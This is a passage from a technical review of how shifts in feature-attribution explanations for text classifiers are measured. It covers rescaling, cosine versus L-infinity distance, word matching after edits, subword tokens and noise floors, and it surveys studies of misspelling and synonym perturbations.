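B is twice as large as C in the original scores, but the two tie when we divide by the largest score. A claim that one perturbation changed the attributions more than another can therefore depend on how the scores were preprocessed.

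All four ways of rescaling remove strength, which is sometimes the only difference between two maps. *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks* (2019) used Guided Backpropagation, a gradient-based method, to explain a network's scores for different classes in photographs containing several kinds of object. The maps for different classes highlighted almost the same pixels but differed in the size of their values, and rescaling each map for display hid that difference.

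Using one scale for all the vectors avoids this. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) points out that scaling each heat map by its own maximum makes weak and strong explanations look equally important. It instead divides all the maps in a set by the same number, the 99th percentile of the scores, which outliers affect less than the maximum. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) divides by the largest value found across 1,000 test images. In the film review, dividing both E and E′ by the length of E alone gives L-infinity distances of 0.43, 0.65 and 0.32 for A, B and C, so change A is still visible, although the distances are no longer in the original units.

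Rescaling each vector separately can also make the L-infinity distance identify the wrong word. Suppose "brilliant" falls from 0.80 to 0.45 and no other score changes. After dividing by the largest score, "brilliant" is 1 both times, while "funny" seems to rise from 0.50 to 0.89. Dividing by Euclidean length also identifies "funny", but only narrowly, with a change of 0.18 compared with 0.17 for "brilliant". Dividing by the sum correctly identifies "brilliant" in this case, with a change of 0.14 compared with 0.07 for "funny". Using the original scores to find the word responsible avoids this error.

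Dividing by the largest score also lets one noisy estimate change every rescaled score. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, consider this method suitable for displaying heat maps but not for measuring distances between them. They divide by the root-mean-square score instead. This is the same as dividing by Euclidean length and then multiplying by √n, which keeps a typical score near 1 in texts of any length. If vectors are simply scaled to length 1, a typical score is 0.1 in a 100-word text and about 0.45 in a five-word text, so an L-infinity distance of 0.1 is a much larger change relative to the scores in the longer text.

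Binder and colleagues also reject the standard deviation, because it measures distance from the mean score rather than from zero. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016), on models that predict where people look in a picture, lists two common methods that subtract either the minimum or the mean before dividing. Both methods can make a word that opposed the prediction seem to support it, but only subtracting the mean can make a word that supported the prediction seem to oppose it.

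Dividing each score by the sum of absolute scores gives shares, which are easy to explain to someone who has never seen a raw score. In change B, for example, "brilliant" drops from 50% of the total to 20%. *Beyond Predictive Fairness* (2026) takes heat maps from a model that screens for diabetic eye disease, divides each by its sum, and compares the results across demographic groups as probability distributions. This requires non-negative scores, because signed scores can give negative shares, which can't be probabilities.

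A common workaround is to take absolute values before computing cosine similarity, but this can make unrelated explanations look moderately alike. *Does Explainability Transfer?* takes absolute values because some of the methods it compares produce signed scores and others don't. Two long vectors of independent Gaussian noise have a cosine similarity of about 0, but taking absolute values raises it to 2/π, or about 0.64.

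*A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) reports a related effect with real attributions. Other researchers had replaced a digit classifier's trained weights with random ones and found that the Integrated Gradients explanations hardly changed, judging by the rank correlation of absolute scores. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0. Part of the original agreement came from black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical image and always score zero because the baseline is also black. These shared zeros inflate a rank correlation but don't affect the cosine similarity or L-infinity distance of the original scores.

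In theory, the most natural divisor is the difference between the model's output and its baseline output, because completeness makes each rescaled score a share of that difference. It is also the divisor most sensitive to small changes in the scores. If two words score 0.50 and −0.40, the difference is 0.10 and the shares are 5 and −4. If the negative score then moves to −0.45, the difference falls to 0.05 and the shares become 10 and −9, so a change of 0.05 in one word's score produces an L-infinity distance of 5. If the output crosses the baseline, the shares change sign even for words whose scores stayed the same. Dividing by the absolute value of the difference prevents these sign changes, but the shares still become very large when the difference is close to zero.

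The other three divisors are safe in that example because the individual scores are large, but they fail when all the scores are near zero. Suppose a sentence gives the classifier almost no evidence, and two of its words change from (0.003, 0.001) to (0.001, 0.003) while the rest stay at zero. The L-infinity distance of the original scores is 0.002, which is negligible next to the film review's scores. The cosine similarity is 0.60, and the L-infinity distance after scaling to length 1 is 0.63, so by both measures the shift would look larger than change B. This happened with Sundararajan and Taly's randomised networks, where the attributions added up to nearly zero but a picture scaled to the full range of brightness didn't show it. Checking the length of both vectors before dividing by it would catch such cases.

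## What was found when both measures were used on altered sentences

Atmakuri and colleagues seem to be the only researchers who have applied both cosine similarity and L-infinity distance to explanations of altered sentences. Their experiments, which they call preliminary, show that small edits can change an explanation greatly, as measured by cosine similarity, but provide little evidence of how often the two measures disagree.

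### Four kinds of edit

Atmakuri and colleagues used 872 sentences from SST-2, a standard collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. A version of the language model RoBERTa predicted their labels with 94% accuracy, and the researchers used Integrated Gradients to explain each prediction. They then edited each sentence, generally changing at most 30% of its words, and explained the new prediction. An edit succeeded if the predicted label stayed the same but the explanation changed substantially.

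| Edit | Average words edited | Sentences whose label changed | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misspelling ("astounding" to "astoumding") | 1.8 | 4.3% | 86.0% |
| Synonym | 1.6 | 9.0% | 67.1% |
| Inflection (another form of the same word) | 2.0 | 1.2% | 39.5% |
| Deletion | 3.0 | 5.5% | 32.1% |

For most sentences, the cosine similarity between the explanations before and after misspelling was around 0.4, an angle of about 66 degrees. It was below 0.6 for about 770 of the 872 sentences. To check that the edits preserved meaning, Atmakuri and colleagues compared the original and misspelled sentences using S-BERT, a model that gives sentences of similar meaning similar vectors. For 705 sentences (81%), the S-BERT similarity was above 0.7 while the cosine similarity of the explanations was below 0.5.

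All these results are based on cosine similarity, with low values counted as successes. L-infinity distance appears only in a histogram for the four edits, with no threshold or success rate. We can't calculate the missing distances from the cosine values, because even after both vectors are rescaled to length 1, two explanations of a 20-word sentence with a cosine similarity of 0.4 can have an L-infinity distance anywhere from 0.24 to 1.10.

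The search for damaging edits also used cosine similarity, so the histogram shows the L-infinity distances of sentences chosen for a different purpose.

The success rates don't reliably show which kind of edit is most harmful, because the edits had different targets. Misspelling started with the word that had the highest attribution, while deletion removed the words with the lowest. In the film review, misspelling would change "brilliant" and deletion would remove "little" or "film". Even if both edits had the same effect, reducing the target's score to zero and leaving the other scores unchanged, the cosine similarity would be 0.51 for "brilliant" and 0.99 for "film".

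The amount of searching also affected the success rate. Deleting one word succeeded for only 7% of sentences and deleting two words for 65 of 755 (9%), compared with 32% when the search could continue. The thresholds may also have differed, since Atmakuri and colleagues mention 0.6 for misspelling and 0.5 for the deletion search, but this can't explain much of the gap between misspelling and deletion. At a threshold of 0.5, misspelling would have a success rate of at least 76% even if every misspelt sentence whose label changed was among the 705 with a cosine similarity below that.

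It is also unclear how many of the successes reflect faults in Integrated Gradients. A model might recognise "astounding" but not "astoumding", and reach the same label by relying on the other words. An explanation with higher scores for those words would then be accurate. Atmakuri and colleagues suggest that misspelling the top word may spread its attribution over the rest of the sentence.

### Matching words after a deletion

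Measuring the change after a deletion requires choosing what to compare with the deleted word's old score. Suppose someone deletes "brilliant" from the film review and the other four words keep the same scores.

| Treatment of the missing word | Vectors compared | Cosine similarity | L-infinity distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put 0 in its place | (0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) and (0, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.51 | 0.80 |
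| Drop it from both vectors | (0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) twice | 1.00 | 0 |
| Slide the other words forward | (0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0) | 0.99 | 0.40 |

The first two treatments measure different things. Putting 0 in the gap counts the loss of "brilliant" as part of the shift, which is reasonable for measuring how the whole explanation changed. By completeness, the output has also fallen by 0.8 relative to the baseline. Dropping the word from the comparison shows whether the remaining words kept their scores.

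Sliding the words forward is a mistake because it compares "funny" with "brilliant" and "warm" with "funny". The cosine similarity is high only because the scores in this review fall steadily from left to right. If the review were "Little film: brilliant, funny, warm", with the same score for each word, deleting "little" and sliding the rest forward would give a cosine similarity of 0.57 and an L-infinity distance of 0.70. Putting 0 in the gap instead would give 0.99 and 0.10. Padding the shorter vector at the end in code causes the same misalignment without warning.

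Putting 0 in the gap also limits how high the cosine similarity can be. If the deleted word accounts for a share s of the original vector's squared length, then

cos(E, E′) ≤ √(1 − s)

because the new vector has no component in that word's direction, and the closest it can come to E is to match the remaining words exactly. "Brilliant" accounts for 74% of the squared length, so the limit is 0.51. Deleting a dominant word therefore always looks like a large shift, however stable the rest of the explanation is.

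Atmakuri and colleagues don't say how they matched words after a deletion. The choice between the first two treatments matters little when the deleted word has a score near zero. Most of their deletions left the cosine similarity high, which suggests that they avoided sliding, since sliding would have lowered it.

*SyntaxShap* (2024) does describe its matching. It compares sentences with and without a negation, leaving out the negation word so that the vectors have equal lengths and can be compared. This ignores any attribution given to "not", the word that reversed the meaning. *SyntaxShap* also takes the cosine similarity of the words' ranks instead of their scores, and this similarity never gets very low. For five words whose ranks are exactly reversed, it is still 0.64.

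*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) pairs corresponding tokens in active sentences and their passive versions, then correlates their ranks. This works for words that appear in both versions. But if "the critic praised the film" becomes "the film was praised by the critic", then "was" and "by" have no partners, and researchers still have to choose one of the treatments in the table for them.

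Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*, note that an edit can change the explanation indirectly, by changing the prediction, and directly, by altering the number or positions of the tokens. They consider separating these effects a major challenge. Their suggestions include looking at the scores of the edited words and averaging the changes over the whole sentence. In the film-review example, reporting the edited and unedited words separately would show that the score for "brilliant" fell by 0.8 and no other score changed.

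### Misspelt words and their pieces

Misspelling causes a similar problem even though no word disappears. A common word is often a single token. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) added small random errors to such words and found that they split into two to five tokens. For example, "develfopment" became "dev", "elf", "op" and "ment". *TokSuite* (2025) observed that this tends to affect tokenizers that keep words whole more than those that use smaller pieces.

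A researcher then has to combine the pieces' attributions, or otherwise compare them with the original word's attribution. For example, a misspelt "brilliant" might split into three pieces with scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, while the other words' scores stay the same.

| Treatment of the pieces | New score for "brilliant" | Cosine similarity | L-infinity distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add them up | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 |
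| Keep the score furthest from zero | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Average them | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Leave them separate and match by position | none | 0.84 | 0.30 |

Only adding up the scores of a word's pieces shows that the word's contribution to the output is unchanged. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds up SHAP scores for this reason. In *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) considered the second and third treatments and chose the second, objecting that an average dilutes the score when pieces of the same word have opposite signs.

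This is a fair objection to averaging, but it isn't a reason to use the largest piece instead of the sum. If two pieces score 0.5 and −0.4, the word's net contribution is 0.1. The average, 0.05, is half that, and the largest piece, 0.5, is five times that. A reader may want to know that the pieces have opposite signs, but a single score per word can't show this.

If Atmakuri and colleagues averaged the pieces when comparing explanations after a misspelling, as they did when choosing words to delete, part of the 86.0% success rate may come from the averaging. Nobody seems to have tested this inference, but one can calculate how large the effect could be.

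Suppose that misspelt words split into k pieces each, that the pieces add up to the old score, and that nothing else changes. Averaging then divides the misspelt words' scores by k. Let a be the length of the part of E that belongs to those words and b the length of the rest. The cosine similarity is

(a²/k + b²) / (√(a² + b²) × √(a²/k² + b²))

and it is lowest when a² = k × b², where it equals

2√k / (k + 1)

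The lowest cosine similarity that averaging alone can produce is 0.94 when a word splits into two pieces, 0.87 for three and 0.75 for five. The film review is close to the worst case for three pieces, because "brilliant" accounts for 74% of the squared length and the similarity is lowest when that share is 75%. Averaging alone can push the similarity below 0.6 only if a word splits into more than nine pieces.

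Averaging alone therefore can't explain a typical cosine similarity of 0.4, but it could still make a modest shift count as a success. Averaging three pieces can turn the vector by up to 30 degrees, and the threshold, a cosine similarity of 0.6, is an angle of 53 degrees. In principle, an explanation that had really turned by only 23 degrees, a cosine similarity of 0.92, could end up at the threshold. L-infinity distance is more vulnerable to averaging, because averaging three pieces always removes two-thirds of the word's score, which is a large change if the word is important.

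The simplest test would be to repeat the comparison with sums. A control used in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) could go further. They compared misspelt words with correctly spelt words that they had split into the same number of tokens. For example, the misspelling "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg", and the control splits "young" into "y" and "oung". If explanations changed as much for the control as for the misspelling, the cause would be the splitting rather than the wrong letters.

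### Synonym attacks with other measures

An earlier experiment by Sinha and colleagues included the same combination of Integrated Gradients, RoBERTa and SST-2 as the work by Atmakuri and colleagues, who describe theirs as the first attempt of its kind. Sinha and colleagues replaced words with close synonyms, chose the replacements that moved the explanation furthest in Euclidean distance, and then judged the result by Spearman's rank correlation, which is the Pearson correlation of the ranks.

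| Share of words replaced | Correlation after the search | Correlation with random choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 10% | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 10–20% | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 20–30% | 0.51 | 0.60 |

The random choices, a comparison the 2022 experiment lacks, show that ordinary synonyms already change the words' attribution ranking considerably and that the search changes it further. The averages slightly understate the change because Sinha and colleagues counted negative correlations as zero.

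Ivankay and colleagues ran a much broader test, covering five datasets of news and reviews, six kinds of model and three explanation methods. They measured changes in the explanations with Pearson correlation. For each word, their attack tries up to 15 synonyms and keeps the one that changes the explanation most without changing the predicted class. The attack lowered the correlation more than random replacement did for every dataset, model and method. For Integrated Gradients, no kind of model was significantly more robust than the others.

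Ivankay and colleagues also tested whether the attack depends more on which words it replaces or on which synonyms it uses. Choosing the words at random but the synonyms carefully was only slightly less effective than the full attack, while choosing the words carefully but the synonyms at random was only slightly more effective than choosing both at random. The choice of synonym therefore matters more, at least for this attack. The attacker may not need access to the model, because a fixed list of replacements, such as "cinematographic" for "movie", also lowered the correlations.

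These attacks don't always preserve meaning, however. In one of Ivankay and colleagues' examples, the attack changes a news story about Romanians pitching a military base to Rumsfeld into one about pitching it to Clinton. The correlation between the explanations falls to −0.07, but the two stories are about different people, so there is less reason to expect their explanations to match.

Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, address this by dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the text:

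k = max over altered texts of (attribution distance / text distance)

A high k means that a barely noticeable edit can change the explanation a lot. Changing "press the delete key" to "hit the delete key" lowers the Pearson correlation to −0.05 and gives a ratio of 30. Changing it to "newspaper the delete key" lowers the correlation only to 0.6 and gives a ratio of 1.1, because the sentence no longer makes sense. The count of 705 sentences in the experiment by Atmakuri and colleagues combines the same two quantities more crudely, by applying one cut-off to each.

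The ratio would also work with cosine distance or L-infinity distance in the numerator, but nobody seems to have compared the results. The correlations above support the general finding that synonyms can change explanations, but they don't confirm the 67.1% success rate because none of them can be converted into either measure.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

No study from these two years seems to report both cosine similarity and L-infinity distance for altered text, or any similar pair of measures for the overall shift and the largest change in a single word. The closest is *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which uses a flip rate and a top-5 overlap. The flip rate is the share of texts whose most important word changes after an edit. The top-5 overlap is the Jaccard index of the five most important words before and after the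 edit. The flip rate fits the phrase "focuses on the most important word" better than L-infinity distance does.

Zhang and colleagues scored each word by deleting it and measuring how far the model's probability for the predicted class fell. They made 64,800 comparisons using sentences altered by typing errors, deletions, shuffled words, synonyms, and translation into German and back. Of the six models, BERT and RoBERTa are encoders, which read a text to represent or classify it, and the other four are decoders, which generate text word by word.

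| Model | Flip rate | Top-5 overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 0.475 | 0.616 |
| RoBERTa | 0.465 | 0.604 |
| Llama 8B | 0.150 | 0.850 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.147 | 0.849 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.119 | 0.866 |
| Llama 70B | 0.083 | 0.894 |

The two measures rank the models almost identically, differing only on models with nearly equal scores. This is some evidence that a one-word measure and a broader one can lead to the same choice of model, but not that they agree about individual sentences, where cosine similarity and L-infinity distance can differ most. Both measures also depend only on ranks, so neither reflects how much any score changed.

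The large gap between encoders and decoders also needs careful interpretation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their decoders are far larger than their encoders, so size could be the cause. Ties between word scores could also cause it. If a decoder is so confident that removing any single word leaves its probability unchanged, every word scores zero. A tie-breaking rule that picks the leftmost word would then choose the first word both before and after the edit, and the explanation would count as stable. Zhang and colleagues raise the concern about very confident models, but they check only whether the gap remains when the predicted label stays the same, which doesn't rule out ties as the cause.

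The formula for the flip rate also compares the position of the top word, so deleting an earlier word would count as a flip even if the top word stayed the same. That would fit the encoders' high flip rates for deletion (0.834) and shuffling (0.692). But translating a text into German and back can also move words, and the encoders' flip rate for that change was only about 0.03, so the code may match words in a way the formula doesn't show.

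The encoders' flip rate for synonyms was also about 0.03, far lower than the 67.1% success rate for synonyms in the 2022 experiment. The results don't contradict each other, because Zhang and colleagues chose synonyms at random, while Atmakuri and colleagues searched for damaging ones. Cosine similarity can also fall a long way without the top word changing, and the two studies used different explanation methods.

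Other recent work on text reports only broad measures. Sakib and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity for BERT on SST-2 fell from 0.110 to 0.095 after paraphrasing. But each average is over pairs of different sentences with the same label, so the fall doesn't measure how much paraphrasing changed any one sentence's explanation. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026) uses Spearman's correlation to track explanations of the same sentences during training, and names cosine similarity as a possible replacement.

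*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* adds random noise to the model's input, computes the standard deviation of each token's score and averages these over the text. In a 100-token text where one token has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the rest have 0.01, the average is only about 0.015. Taking the largest standard deviation instead would have given a worst-word measure and identified the unstable token with no extra computation.

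*Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) gives an example from outside text of cosine similarity missing changes that other measures detect. It computes attribution scores for models that detect attacks on networks of connected devices, and perturbs the models' inputs by increasing amounts. Cosine similarity fell only moderately, even as the top five features changed and the total absolute change in the scores grew. The inputs are tables of numbers whose columns stay in the same place, so mismatched words or split tokens can't explain why the measures differed.

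## How large a shift must be before it counts

Atmakuri and colleagues counted an edit as a success once the cosine similarity fell below 0.6. *XU-RS* rejects an attribution calculation if repeating it typically gives a cosine similarity below 0.99. The limits differ because an edited sentence may need a different explanation, whereas two calculations on the same prompt should agree. Judging whether a similarity of 0.9 is high or low therefore requires knowing what changed and how much the explanation varies when nothing changes.

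### Why a fixed cut-off does not carry over

A cut-off for cosine similarity is hard to set mainly because some explainers produce noisier scores than others. In a long text, random noise a tenth the size of the typical score lowers the cosine similarity to about 0.995, while noise half the size of the typical score lowers it to about 0.89. With a cut-off of 0.95, nearly every rerun of a precise explainer would therefore pass and nearly every rerun of a noisy one would fail, although nothing has changed in either case.

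The L-infinity distance is also harder to interpret because it is in the same units as the attributions. If those are log-odds, a change of 0.3 can move a prediction from 50% to 57%, but only from 99% to 99.3%. The largest change expected from noise also grows with the length of the text, so even one model may need several cut-offs.

Rank measures have the same problem. In Burger and colleagues' tests, LIME looked fairly stable or highly unstable at the same 50% threshold, depending on the measure used. Conti and colleagues likewise conclude that no value of their own threshold is best in every case, and they suggest a stricter one for medical diagnosis than for exploratory work.

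### Measuring the noise floor

The alternative is to measure the noise floor, the attribution shift that appears when nothing relevant has changed. The procedure has five steps.

1. Fix the text, the model, the baseline and the explainer's settings. Let only the irrelevant source of variation differ between runs, such as the random sampling in SHAP.
2. Compute the explanation several times.
3. Compare pairs of runs, and record the cosine similarity and the L-infinity distance of each pair.
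4. Set a floor for each measure near the bad end of its own spread. For cosine similarity this is a low value, and for L-infinity distance a high one.
5. Edit the text, explain it with the same settings, and call the shift real only if it lies beyond the floor.

Suppose that four runs of a sampling explainer on the unchanged film review give these invented scores.

| Run | Brilliant | Funny | Warm | Little | Film |
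| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

The four runs form six pairs, with cosine similarities from 0.988 to 0.997 and L-infinity distances from 0.04 to 0.10. If we use the least similar pair as the threshold, a shift counts as real only if the cosine similarity is below 0.988 or the L-infinity distance is above 0.10. The next table compares four possible edits with run 1.

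| Effect of the edit | E′ | Cosine similarity | L-infinity distance | Beyond the floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small changes throughout | (0.76, 0.42, 0.18, 0.12, 0.12) | 0.998 | 0.04 | neither |
| Every score falls by 15% | (0.68, 0.34, 0.17, 0.085, 0.085) | 1.000 | 0.12 | L-infinity only |
| Every score moves by 0.09 | (0.71, 0.49, 0.29, 0.01, 0.19) | 0.977 | 0.09 | cosine only |
| Only "brilliant" drops, to 0.50 | (0.50, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10) | 0.975 | 0.30 | both |

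A fixed cosine cut-off of 0.95 would have missed all four. The measures still disagree with the floors applied, but noise no longer explains the disagreement.

Four runs are too few for a reliable test. Suppose a shift counts only if it is more extreme than all n earlier comparisons, which are independent. If nothing has changed and the new comparison is no noisier than the earlier ones, each of the n + 1 is equally likely to be the most extreme, so the chance of a false alarm is 1/(n + 1). Keeping that chance to 5% takes 19 independent comparisons, or 38 runs in separate pairs. The six pairs above share runs, so they contain less information than six independent pairs, which would give a false alarm one time in seven. Even at 5%, a test on 872 sentences would produce about 44 false alarms, and up to twice as many if a shift by either measure counts. The edited text also needs its own reruns,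 because its explanation may be noisier than the original's.

Rerunning a deterministic method such as Integrated Gradients gives identical attributions, so a floor measured from reruns is zero and every shift would count as real. A useful floor has to come from another harmless variation, such as a different number of integration steps, a new training seed, or randomly chosen synonyms when the real test searches for damaging ones.

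A floor set by rerunning the explainer can be far too low for comparing two trained models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) reports tests on neural networks trained on a breast-cancer dataset with 30 features, which form 435 pairs. It counts a pair as unstable if the order of its two features flipped more than 10% of the time. When a sampling version of SHAP was rerun on one network, 11% of pairs were unstable with 50 background cases standing in for absent features, and 4% with 200. Across 20 networks trained from different seeds, 87% were unstable. These figures describe rankings, but the same mismatch could affect cosine similarity and L-infinity distance.

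A shift larger than the noise floor may still be too small to matter. If an explainer's noise is 0.001, a change of 0.005 in the score for "brilliant" is easy to detect, but the film review's explanation looks the same as before.

### Separate limits on direction and size

*XU-RS*, a September 2026 method for explaining a language model's uncertainty, requires repeated calculations to have a median cosine similarity of at least 0.99 and a median relative Euclidean distance of at most 0.10. The study that applied these limits used four synthetic medical questions.

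Cosine similarity depends only on the vectors' directions, while relative distance also depends on their size. If every score rises by 20%, the cosine similarity is 1.00, but the relative distance is 0.17, which exceeds the limit. The distance limit is stricter for any single pair, so cosine similarity is mainly useful for diagnosis. If it is almost exactly 1 when the distance exceeds its limit, the vector has changed in length.

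*XU-RS* also required a median rank correlation of at least 0.95 and a median gap of at most 0.01 between the sum of the attributions and the output difference it should equal. The table gives the medians for three kinds of baseline.

| Baseline | Rank correlation | Relative distance | Gap in the sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other training prompts | 0.995 | 0.156 | 0.065 |
| Same prompt without a key test result | 1.000 | 0.038 | 0.014 |
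| All zeros | 0.984 | 0.338 | 0.643 |

All three pass the ranking test, only one passes the distance test, and none passes the test on the sum. Repeats can therefore agree closely even when their scores add up to the wrong total. Using more integration steps and higher numerical precision reduced the largest gap for the baseline without the test result to about 0.00001.

Attributions can add up accurately to the wrong difference. Comparing two prompts of different lengths required aligning their tokens, which altered the baseline. In one case the test result lowered the model's uncertainty by 0.479, but against the aligned baseline it appeared to raise uncertainty by 0.003. The attributions added up almost exactly to 0.003. A noise floor would not reveal this kind of error, because every rerun repeats it.

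*XU-RS* calls its thresholds "operational choices", which seems right. They come from four questions and apply to vectors with one entry for every number in the embeddings, before the entries are summed for each word. A relative distance of 0.10 limits the L-infinity distance to a tenth of the vector's norm, which is a weak limit when the vector has many entries. With 10,000 entries, one entry could change by ten times the size of a typical entry and still pass both tests. Checking the largest change separately would close that gap.

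### Score gaps compared with noise

A reader of a ranked list needs to know whether the gap between two features' scores is larger than the noise in those scores. In August 2026 Conti and colleagues proposed a measure of this called attribution separability. They run an explainer many times and draw a smooth curve of the distribution of each feature's scores. For two features, they divide the area that the curves share by the total area the curves cover, and subtract the result from 1. A separability of 0 means the curves coincide, and 1 means they don't overlap.

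If both curves are Gaussian with standard deviation σ and their centres are Δ apart, the separability is

d = (2Φ(z) − 1) / Φ(z), with z = Δ / 2σ

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. Solving for a required separability l gives Φ(z) = 1/(2 − l), which turns each threshold into a gap. The last column assumes that the two features' errors are independent.

| Required separability | Smallest gap between scores | Chance that one run reverses the order |
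| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.86σ | 27% |
| 0.80 | 1.93σ | 9% |
| 0.90 | 2.67σ | 3% |
| 0.95 | 3.34σ | 1% |

Conti and colleagues tried all four thresholds and mainly used 0.90. They define an explanation as k-stable if k is the largest number of top features that are all separable from one another. With σ = 0.05 in the film review, separable scores must be at least 0.13 apart. "Brilliant", "funny" and "warm" meet this condition, so k is 3. The definition doesn't compare features inside the top k with those outside it, however. "Warm" leads "little" by only 0.10, so "little" could still take third place in some runs.

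The group version of the test requires every feature in the group to be separable from every feature outside it. For LIME on a customer dataset, the top six features passed about 60% of the time and the top four only about 30%, so a longer list can be safer than a shorter one.

Separability compares two features in one explanation, but it can also be applied to attribution shifts. For L-infinity distance, one could compare each word's scores over repeated runs before and after the edit, and report the word whose two score distributions overlap least. For cosine similarity, one could compare the similarities among reruns of the original with those between original and edited runs. Nobody seems to have tested either version, and Conti and colleagues' experiments cover only tabular data.

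A high separability also doesn't make an explanation correct. As Conti and colleagues point out, an explainer that always returns the same arbitrary scores would be perfectly stable. Two features with equal average scores can even have a separability near 1 if one is much noisier than the other.

Caraker and colleagues estimate the chance that a retrained model reverses the usual order of two features as Φ(−gap/noise), where the gap is the average difference between the two features' scores and the noise is the standard deviation of that difference across retrained models. Among 1,325 pairs of correlated features, the formula predicted a reversal rate of 22.7% for gaps between half and one times the noise, and the observed rate was 22.9%. For smaller gaps it predicted 40%, but the observed rate was 18%, so it overestimates how often features with nearly equal scores switch order.

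Their theorem concerns rankings that are supposed to hold for every such model. It assumes that, for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. No ranking can then be faithful to each model's scores, stable across models, and complete, meaning it places every feature above or below every other. A complete ranking must put one of the two features above the other, and a stable ranking keeps that order for every model. Some model scores them in the opposite order, so the ranking is not faithful to that model.

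The theorem covers the overall importance of features, averaged over a dataset, rather than one fixed model's explanations of a sentence before and after an edit. It also sets no minimum shift for either measure, because near-tied features can swap places with hardly any change in their scores. Correlation between features doesn't guarantee frequent reversals. In data on 32,581 loans, Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs, although the borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86. Age was about three times as important, which kept their order stable.

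For language models, they offer an experiment instead of a proof. They fine-tuned DistilBERT on SST-2 with five random seeds and scored each token by the attention it received, meaning how heavily the model weighted it when processing the other tokens. The order was unstable for 14.5% of adjacent word pairs, including "not" and "bad". Three passes through the training data gave the same figure as one.

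One differing run out of five is enough to make a pair unstable, so the 14.5% may include pairs that the other four runs ranked the same way. The rankings of whole sentences had an average correlation of 0.956 between runs. Attention scores don't satisfy the assumptions behind the paper's more detailed results, and Caraker and colleagues call the finding "preliminary evidence", not an extension of the theorem.

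### A faulty explanation or a different model response

As with the misspelling of "astounding", a shift above the noise floor can come from a fault in the explanation or from a real change in how the model reached its answer.

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, demonstrate the second possibility with a small neural network. They moved some inputs slightly without changing the predicted class. For some of these inputs, the network's internal representation ended up far from the original input's representation and close to the representations of the other class. Agarwal and colleagues argue that explanations should differ in such cases.

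*Rethinking Robustness* (December 2025) argues that common tests can make a sound explanation method look unstable when the model itself is fragile, because they use small perturbations taken from research on fooling classifiers. In one of its examples, the model misclassified about half of the altered images with random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel, and 85% with noise of up to 0.06. Tests that keep only images whose predicted label is unchanged still allow large changes in the model's confidence.

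*Rethinking Robustness* addresses this by comparing an image only with similar images whose raw score for the predicted class is within a margin δ of the original's. A generator network, trained separately for each image, produces these similar images. The paper tested attribution methods on well-trained and badly trained models. Under an older sensitivity measure, Integrated Gradients was the least robust method on the well-trained CIFAR-10 model but the fourth most robust on the badly trained one. Under the new measure, the methods ranked in the same order on both.

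This consistency is weaker evidence than it looks because the new measure averages plain Euclidean distances, so a method whose scores are generally small will seem robust on any model. L-infinity distance would have the same flaw, but cosine similarity would not. The margin was also wide. The example images allow δ = 5, which can change the odds of the predicted class by a factor of about 150 if the other raw scores don't change. By completeness, the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores must then also change by up to 5 (with a fixed baseline), and that part of the shift comes from the change in the model's output rather than from a flaw in the method.

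For text, a researcher could keep only rewrites whose raw score stays within a small δ of the original's, and then apply either measure. But a model can produce the same output while relying on different words. If "brilliant" and "funny" swap attribution scores, the output is unchanged, the cosine similarity is 0.81 and the L-infinity distance is 0.40. The test would count this as a fault in the explanation even if the model had really switched from one word to the other.

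### Dividing the shift by something else

Other remedies keep all the edits and divide the attribution shift by the size of some other change. The ratio k from Ivankay and colleagues divides by the change in the text. One of their text distances uses a sentence encoder, a model of the same kind as S-BERT:

text distance = (1 − cosine similarity of the two sentence vectors) / 2

Another is the relative rise in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. This works for clumsy edits, but correcting a misspelling can lower the perplexity and make the ratio negative.

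Cosine distance fits the sentence-encoder version well. For a small angle θ, 1 − cos θ is about θ²/2, so if an edit half as large turns both vectors half as far, both cosine distances fall to a quarter and their ratio stays the same. L-infinity distance would fall only by half, so its ratio to the text distance would double. Dividing L-infinity distance by the square root of the text distance avoids this doubling. With either measure, when an edit is tiny, a small error in the text distance can change the ratio a lot. In the "hit the delete key" example, the text distance is about 0.02, and an error of 0.005 in it could put the ratio anywhere from 21 to 35.

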